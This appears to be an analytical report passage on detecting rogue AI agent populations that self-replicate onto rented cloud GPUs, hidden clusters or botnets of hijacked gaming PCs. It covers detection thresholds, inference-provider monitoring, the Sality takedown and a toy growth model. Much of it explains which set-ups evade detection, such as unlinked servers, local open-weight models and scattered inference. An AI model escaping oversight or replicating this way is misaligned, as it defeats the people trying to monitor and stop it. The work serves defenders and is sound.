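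After that, a small model running entirely on one machine uses very little of the connection. Three agents, each writing 20 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, would produce 21 megabytes a day, about as much as half a minute of high-definition video. They might also fetch web pages, but the household already produces that kind of traffic.

Splitting a large model over several PCs can produce far more upload traffic than a home normally does. In the BloomBee tests described earlier, each machine passed on about 13 kilobytes per token. A machine in the middle of the chain, serving 32 requests at a total of 108 tokens a second, would upload 1.4 megabytes a second, or 121 gigabytes a day. An ordinary home uploads perhaps 1 or 2 gigabytes a day, so the machine would upload as much in a day as the home does in two to four months.

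That would add up to about 3.6 terabytes a month. Some American internet providers have charged extra above about 1.2 terabytes, so the owner might notice a higher bill.

| Trace on one home PC | Mining | Whole small model | Part of a large split model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of download | Small | 17.5 GB | About 24 GB, for a trillion-parameter model over 21 cards |
| Graphics memory used | Often a few GB | Most of a 24 GB card | Nearly all of a 24 GB card |
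| Upload per day | Very little | About 21 MB of text | 3.8 GB for one agent, 121 GB for 32 |
| Regular contacts | Usually a mining pool | No pool needed | The next machine in the chain |

The upload figures for the split model come from tests of a 30-billion-parameter model and assume it runs all day. A larger model would probably upload more data per token but produce fewer tokens.

Heavy uploading also has innocent causes, such as security cameras, video streaming and online backups. Steady uploading to the same few home IP addresses, day and night, is less common. An internet provider that investigated a customer with this pattern could see which addresses the PC exchanged data with, and those might belong to the other machines running the same model. If they belonged to another provider's customers, it would need that company's help to identify them.

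A lasting rise in a home's electricity use together with steady uploads would be more suspicious than either alone. But electricity companies and internet providers don't normally compare their records, and they have little reason to start.

### One sample, many machines

An investigator doesn't have to notice every machine separately if they all run the same software. Suppose that in any month there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone finds the software on a given hijacked PC and sends a sample to a security company. For *N* machines, and with *q* as the chance for each one,

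chance of at least one sample = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

The chance is about 1 percent a month for 100 machines, 10 percent for 1,000, 63 percent for 10,000 and over 99.9 percent for 100,000. *q* is invented and the machines aren't independent, but the chance of a sample still grows with the size of the botnet, even when each machine is very hard to notice.

A security company that has a sample of the code can update its products to detect it on other customers' computers. The sample may also show how the hijacked machines contact whoever controls them. The mining software that Microsoft examined used a built-in digital certificate to check that it had reached the right server. Microsoft found three internet addresses that presented the same certificate, and through them it found related campaigns.

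This identified some of the attackers' servers, but not the victims. The takedown of Sality, a botnet that had infected PCs since at least 2003, went further. Sality had no central server for the police to seize. The infected machines communicated directly with each other (Martin 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the security company, working with the police, cut the operator off on 31 August 2026. Its researchers had taken the malware apart to learn how the machines communicated. Machines in a Sality network accepted any computer that followed the same rules as they did, so CrowdStrike could add its own. Each infected PC checked every 40 minutes whether its known contacts were still online, and CrowdStrike used these checks to replace the real contacts with its own computers.

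The infected PCs now contact CrowdStrike instead of each other. The company counts more than 15,000 of them, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, is working with internet providers to warn the owners. CrowdStrike has also published patterns based on fixed cryptographic keys in Sality's code, so anyone can check a computer's memory for Sality.

Owners of computers infected with Sality were "typically unaware" of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. But the code these machines shared eventually exposed the whole network.

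According to Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*, it took 23 years to disrupt Sality, which researchers first observed in 2003, and Europol, the EU's police agency, had supported efforts against it since 2017. A CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out. A sample of the malware makes it possible to expose a network, but someone still has to do the work, and police in several countries may have to cooperate.

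Even the size of a known botnet can be hard to measure. Europol says the Sality botnet had more than a million infected machines at its peak, and links more than 11 million internet addresses to it over its lifetime. A home's internet address can change, so one PC may account for many of those addresses.

A second takedown came much sooner after the botnets appeared. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). The oldest, Aisuru, had been active since at least August 2024, about 19 months earlier. Kimwolf, an offshoot that started in October 2025, had been active for about five months.

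The botnets were easy to notice because their operators used them to knock websites and networks offline by flooding them with traffic. *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one attack by Aisuru and Kimwolf lasted only 35 seconds but reached a record 31.4 terabits a second. The botnets also relied on control servers and web domains that the authorities could seize.

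The 3 million devices are weak evidence of how many home machines could run AI, because they were mostly devices such as routers, cameras and television boxes, which don't have enough memory for a capable model. A population that only ran inference would have no need to attack anyone, so it would be more like Sality. But for the past eight years Sality has mainly replaced cryptocurrency addresses that victims had copied, which takes almost no power or memory. A language model would use far more of each PC's power and memory, giving its owner more to notice.

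### Would a rogue population share its code?

Sality was unusually easy to study because its operator couldn't update how the infected machines communicated. CrowdStrike says the machines behaved the same way in 2026 as they had 20 years earlier. AI agents can write software, so a rogue population of them might not stay as uniform, and a sample from one machine might not match a sample from another.

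The model would be harder to vary than the software around it, since every machine running the same version would have the same large file. But if the model were a popular open-weight one, a search for that file would also find people who had downloaded it for their own use.

How many other machines an investigator can find from one sample also depends on whether the machines work together. *Beyond Training* points out that a decentralised inference network at least has an identity that someone can monitor, while a model running alone on a consumer machine has no network supervisor. PCs that run a large model together need each other's addresses, so one of them could lead an investigator to the rest, but a PC running its own small model might have no record of any others.

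Investigators can sometimes get a sample without an infected machine. Symantec set up a decoy server that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 an attack tool tried to use it as its model. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the tool sent the decoy its full instructions. These covered finding new targets, controlling a botnet and installing miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

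People operated that tool, and it used other people's models instead of running one on hijacked PCs. Still, an agent has to send its instructions to whatever model it uses, so an agent that uses a stranger's model risks revealing its plans. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for exposed models or files and attempts to use stolen keys, so Symantec had to find the interesting request among a lot of routine abuse.

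If the code differed from machine to machine, investigators could instead look for habits the agents share. Bollinger and colleagues suggest comparing the web domains that agents prefer, quirks in their language and the cloud companies they choose by default. They rate the method's feasibility and value as medium. Agents that innocent people run on the same model might have many of the same habits.

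## At what size would each way of running AI become visible?

A dedicated cluster with its own building probably becomes visible to outsiders at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Rented GPUs and hijacked home machines have no comparable threshold. A bounced payment, a complaint or one curious owner can expose some of them at any size, and growth makes that more likely. Someone who discovers one part of the operation might not link it to the rest.

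Home PCs can be compared with cloud GPUs and dedicated clusters by counting how many PCs replace one H100. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory has 30 percent of an H100's memory and reads it about 30 percent as fast, so roughly 3.3 cards can do one H100's inference. Assuming each hijacked PC is free for only eight hours a day, it takes ten PCs to replace an H100 that runs around the clock. If the PCs were never switched off, it would take a third as many.

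Each cell in the table gives the likely first observer, the signal and the strength of the evidence. "Measured" means someone has tested this kind of detection on real sites, "analogy" means the evidence comes from a similar crime, and "conjecture" means the only support is reasoning.

| H100-equivalents | Rented GPUs | Dedicated cluster | Hijacked home machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud company: a bounced payment or an abuse complaint (analogy) | Probably nobody: 1 kW looks like a heater (conjecture) | 10 PCs. An owner: heat, noise or a stuttering game (analogy) |
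| 100 | Cloud company: a request for a higher quota (conjecture) | Landlord or electricity company: a steady 100 kW (conjecture) | 1,000 PCs. An owner: a slow PC that someone then examines (analogy) |
| 1,000 | Cloud company's sales staff: a bill of $1.8–2.9 million a month (conjecture) | Electricity company: a request for a 1 MW connection (conjecture) | 10,000 PCs. Security company: the same code on several machines (analogy) |
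| 10,000 | Cloud company: one huge customer, or many accounts with something in common (conjecture) | Satellite analyst: cooling equipment (measured, in one small test) | 100,000 PCs. Security company: several samples of the code a month (analogy) |
| 100,000 | Cloud company: a bill of $183–292 million a month (conjecture) | Satellite analyst: cooling, a substation and permits (measured) | 1 million PCs. Security companies and police: a very large botnet (analogy) |

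The measured entries come from ordinary data centres whose owners weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they add that their work on concealment leaves a lot of uncertainty.

The rental column has the weakest evidence. None of the studies described here tests how large a customer can get before a cloud company asks what it is doing. A customer who spends $2 million a month is more likely to be assigned an account manager than to be investigated. At 100,000 H100-equivalents, the cloud company might need a new building for the customer. Satellite analysts would probably find the building, but they couldn't tell from the images who was renting the chips.

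The home column relies on botnets that did things other than run AI. The roughly 15,000 PCs left in the Sality botnet at its takedown would come to 1,500 H100-equivalents if every one had a large gaming card, which is very unlikely for a botnet that infected ordinary computers. The last row may not be possible, since a million PCs would use between a tenth and all of the suitable cards in the rough estimate given earlier.

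A population could also run on both rented cloud GPUs and hijacked PCs. The cloud company would know only about the GPUs, and a security company that found the malware would know only about the PCs, so neither would know the population's full size.

### Ten thousand H100-equivalents, split three ways

Satellite detection starts to work at the 10,000 row. That much computing could be one 10-megawatt site, 1,250 rented servers with eight GPUs each, or 100,000 home PCs. Splitting it up doesn't save electricity, because about 33,000 of the PCs would be running at any moment, and at an extra 300 watts each they would also draw 10 megawatts.

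The single site performs best. On older chips it could run about 14,000 agents on a trillion-parameter model, and its fast internal network would also suit training. It has few contacts (people or companies that hold a record of it and could raise the alarm), but the chip seller, the landlord and the electricity company each know a lot, and a satellite analyst could find the site without their help. A single discovery or power cut would stop the whole operation.

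Rented servers don't need a building of their own, because they sit among other customers' machines in existing data centres. Inference would lose almost no speed, because 625 pairs of servers, each with its own copy of the model, could run the same 14,000 agents. Training a large model would be much slower unless all the servers shared one fast network, in which case a single cloud company would host all of them. Renting would also mean paying someone $18 million to $29 million a month.

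The home PCs are the most scattered and the least useful. Each card could hold a 35-billion-parameter model and the histories of about three agents, so the PCs running at any moment would have room for 100,000 agents, but on a much smaller model than the trillion-parameter one. To run that larger model, the PCs would have to work in about 1,600 chains of 21 cards each. Each agent would get less than one token a second, and a chain would stop whenever an owner switched off a PC that had no backup.

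| | One 10 MW site | 1,250 rented servers | 100,000 home PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscurity | Visible from above | No new building | No building and no rent |
| Contacts | Few, but well informed | One to several hundred sellers, plus payment firms | 100,000 owners, plus internet providers and security companies |
| Speed on a trillion-parameter model | Normal | Normal | Less than one token a second per agent |
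| Reliability | One failure can stop everything | Pairs fail separately | A third of the PCs available at a time |
| Training a large model | Fast | Slow, unless one network connects them | Very slow |
| Loss from one detection | Everything | One server, or all those linked to it | One PC, or all those with the same code |

By the earlier estimate, the botnet would also need 1 to 10 percent of all the gaming PCs with enough graphics memory. Criminals have built bigger botnets, but mostly from devices that couldn't run a capable model.

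### Twenty-five servers a month, or five hundred

Cloud companies would detect some of the rented servers. If each server has a 2 percent chance of detection in a month, and detecting one doesn't help find the others, the population would lose an average of 25 servers a month (1,250 × 0.02). In most months the number would be between 20 and 30. Each loss usually disables the other server in the pair as well, so about 4 percent of the copies would stop until someone finds a replacement. A population with an income could tolerate these losses. Even without replacements, it would have about 980 servers after a year.

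The 2 percent is invented, because nobody knows the real figure. The assumption that servers are blocked independently matters more. If the servers share five payment cards, with 250 servers on each, and each card has a 2 percent chance of being blocked in a month, the average loss is still 25 servers a month. But the losses are concentrated in about one month in ten, when at least 250 servers are lost at once.

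The result changes much more if investigators follow the links. Say each server again has its own 2 percent chance of detection, but the cloud company then looks up every account with the same card and closes those too. A group of 25 servers survives the month only if nobody detects any of the 25:

chance that a group survives = 0.98^25 ≈ 60 percent

| How the servers are linked | Average loss in the first month |
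|---|---|
| No links | 25 servers |
| 50 groups of 25 | About 500 servers |
| 5 groups of 250 | About 1,240 servers |

The companies' detectors are equally good in all three rows, which differ only in what the companies do after an alert. A shared habit, such as every server contacting the same unusual web address, would reveal a link just as a shared card would. A cloud company can search for such links only among its own customers.

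### What outsiders can see of an agent

The 2 percent chance applies only if someone is able to notice. Bollinger and colleagues tried to identify who that would be in four common set-ups, which differ in where the model runs and where the agent uses its tools.

When a company runs its own agents in the cloud, its software and its model supplier can log every step, though some suppliers let business customers switch off the logging of inputs and outputs. The study calls this set-up "almost entirely opaque" to an investigator working from public sources, who would normally have to wait for a mistake, such as a monitoring page left open to the internet.

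Other agents come built into software that a company buys. The seller has records for all its customers, while each customer gets a filtered view of its own activity. If the same odd behaviour appeared at a hundred customers, only the seller could notice the pattern.

In a hybrid set-up, such as Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, the agent runs on a local machine but uses a remote model for its reasoning. At each reasoning step, it sends an encrypted request to a known internet address. An internet provider can see where the request goes but can't read it.

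A fully local agent runs an open-weight model on its own hardware and, according to the study, leaves almost no traces visible from outside.

Bollinger and colleagues summarise this by saying that visibility shrinks from cloud-hosted to hybrid to local agents. This is true of the records that exist, because fewer companies hold any at each step. But according to the study, an investigator without special access would learn almost as little about a cloud-hosted agent as about a local one. For that investigator, the hybrid agent is the easiest of the three to spot.

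The owner of a machine can also see signs of a local agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that looks for unapproved AI agents on office computers. It reads records that Windows already keeps, including running programs, open connections, recently looked-up internet addresses and files, and combines clues that would each mean little alone. It is designed to catch even a short home-made script that calls a model. An employer can install such a program on every PC it manages, but a cloud company can't normally do that on a customer's server. If the model ran locally, one of the main clues, contact with a known AI service, would also be missing.

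### Why model providers have the best view

Bollinger and colleagues think the best place to look for an uncontrolled agent is at inference providers, the companies that run models for others. A cybersecurity director they interviewed put the minimum hardware for a highly capable model at 8 to 16 GPUs if it is a standard model and 72 or more if it is a mixture-of-experts model. Only a few companies run frontier models, so an agent that relies on such a model has to send its reasoning to one of them, even if its other behaviour looks normal.

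Prices support the same conclusion. The study estimates that a very active agent would write 5 million tokens a day, which would cost about $75 a day, or $2,250 a month. That is less than the monthly rent on two H100s.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether AI agents would copy themselves in a controlled environment. An agent based on an open-weight model had to copy the whole model and start it on new machines. The researchers gave each experiment with such a model four 80-gigabyte GPUs. An agent based on a closed model needed to copy only its own software and settings, because the copy could call the same provider. These copies start much faster, but as their number grows, the provider has more requests to inspect.

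*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once agents have left their original servers and begun to replicate, "there is no single off switch." This is a good description of agents that run their own open-weight models, but if all the agents depend on one provider, that provider nearly has an off switch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that monitoring API calls stops working once AI systems can reliably replicate, but this follows only if the copies no longer need the API.

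The weak point in the argument for watching providers is how many agents would need them. Several interviewees doubted that models on home hardware could do much. One software engineer called models on machines costing under $5,000 "really not that smart." Epoch AI's findings about single gaming cards, described earlier, are less reassuring. The director's 8 to 16 GPUs also amount to only one or two rented servers, so although a capable agent may well need a data centre, it could use one that doesn't belong to a model company.

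Rising hardware prices also support the study. The same engineer said that memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which would push advanced AI towards the cloud. But that wouldn't help the model companies if agents rented GPUs there and loaded their own model.

An ordinary investigator can't see which addresses a stranger's computer contacts, although according to the study, investigators can monitor traffic to model providers without special access or legal powers. The internet provider can see those addresses, and Bollinger and colleagues suggest finding out whether the records that British internet providers must already keep for a year could be used in anonymous, aggregate form. They rate this kind of monitoring as high in value but only medium in feasibility. They rate the feasibility of detecting a system that copies itself across other companies' infrastructure as low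 from public sources and high with regulators' access.

### Where the interviewees had doubts

The study's praise for monitoring providers is based on the views of few people. Four interviews informed its infrastructure chapter, and the strongest endorsement came from the cybersecurity director alone.

The engineer who was unimpressed by local models also advised defenders, as described earlier, to stop trying to tell agents from people. Another interviewee preferred to look at what agents produce and whether it is harmful, because technical traces cause so many false alarms.

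All three experts asked about behaviour considered timing an unreliable clue, partly because an agent that can work nonstop could also work only during office hours. One interviewee described an agent that had worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. The experts considered an agent's actions a better clue. It might do far more work than a task needs, or use the skill of a government hacking team on a trivial target. An outsider can see this behaviour without finding the hardware, but only when the agent does something to somebody else.

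An experienced open-source investigator was sceptical of treating a rogue AI like a human hacking group, calling the comparison "more restrictive than helpful." Analysts can use what they know about a country to guess the aims of a new hacking group it backs, but they have no such history to draw on for a rogue AI.

Nobody has tested this framework on a real rogue AI. The Hugging Face attack is at best a partial test, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. By the study's reasoning, OpenAI had the best view of anyone because it provided the model and owned the infrastructure, yet it took about a week after the attack ended to connect the attack to its agents.

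### Does growth force a population into view?

A population that isn't growing can keep its existing arrangements as long as nobody finds it. To grow, it has to get new servers, money or PCs, and each acquisition involves another person or company that might notice something odd. Renting the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would require an income of at least $18 million a month, and the customers or victims who supplied that money would have their own records. Bollinger and colleagues note that when agents run on their own hardware, a report from someone who dealt with one may be the only outside evidence that anything happened.

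This is a good reason to expect large populations to lose members. Whether they lose them faster than they add new ones is the question that Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, try to put into mathematics. In the simplest version of their model, each of *N* agents makes one attempt to add others in a given period:

change in population per period = *N* × (*κ* × *q* − *μ*)

Here *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *κ* is the average number of agents that a success adds, and *μ* is the share of existing agents lost because someone detects them or their access or money runs out. The population of agents grows if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

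This example for the rented servers covers one month and assumes that agents are spread evenly over the servers and that each success adds half an agent on average (*κ* = 0.5, another invented number). If the agent population loses 2 percent a month, it needs a success rate of 4 percent to grow. If cloud companies follow the links between groups of 25 servers, the population loses about 40 percent and needs a success rate of about 80 percent.

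In this version, population size makes no difference because additions and losses rise together. Crawley and Tanaka then let the agents cooperate on each attempt, so that a larger group is more likely to succeed. Populations below a critical size now die out and those above it grow rapidly, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

This turns the usual argument around, since growth makes the population safer. But Crawley and Tanaka assume that *μ* stays the same at every size, and leave the possibility that bigger populations are easier to detect as an extension. That possibility is what the two sides disagree about. A made-up example shows what it could do, again with *κ* = 0.5:

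| Agents | Chance of success | Added per month | Lost per month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 1% | 2% | Shrinks |
| 10,000 | 10% | 5% | 2% | Grows |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 10% | 15% | Shrinks |

A population that got past the first threshold would stall between 10,000 and a million agents. If it went on losing only 2 percent a month, it would keep growing until it ran short of chips or money, limits the model also leaves out. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and don't offer it as a forecast. They want AI companies to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measure how the agents' combined hacking ability changes, because a test of a few agents could miss the threshold.

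Inference might escape exposure because it runs in small pieces. The 625th pair of rented servers looks no different from the first, so if nothing connects the pairs, cloud companies would catch 2 percent a month however many there were. With 1,250 servers, that is about 25 a month, and the chance that none would be caught in a given month is less than one in a billion. But the companies would probably treat the 25 closed accounts as separate cases of fraud, and this could go on for years without anyone suspecting that a rogue AI was behind them.

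*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that detection itself would make a population harder to find, because the copies that evade it best would replace the others, but it offers no measurements. Removing the most visible members would have this effect slowly. If half of the 1,250 servers had a 3.5 percent chance of detection each month and the other half 0.5 percent, the average among the survivors would fall only from 2 percent to 1.7 percent after a year without replacements. It would fall faster if the population filled the gaps with copies of the survivors. But cloud companies can also learn what to look for from every server they catch.

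Botnets provide evidence for both sides. Sality, which grew to more than a million machines, was detected, but that didn't stop it for 23 years. The botnets that attacked websites drew a much quicker response.

Large training runs, however, slow down when the chips are scattered. A population that wanted to train a frontier model from scratch would have a strong reason to put its chips in one place, making the site large enough to see by satellite. But it might not want to train one, since it could wait a few months and download a better open-weight model.

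That leaves small, scattered inference as the hardest case, and searching harder for it may not be the best use of an inspector's time. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI treaty into watching the chips inspectors know about, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as sites get smaller. By that reasoning, a government worried about groups of 16 chips would do better to track chips from the factory. That wouldn't help with the gaming cards already in people's homes, so finding a botnet of them would still depend on somebody noticing that their PC was running hot and sending in a sample of the malware.
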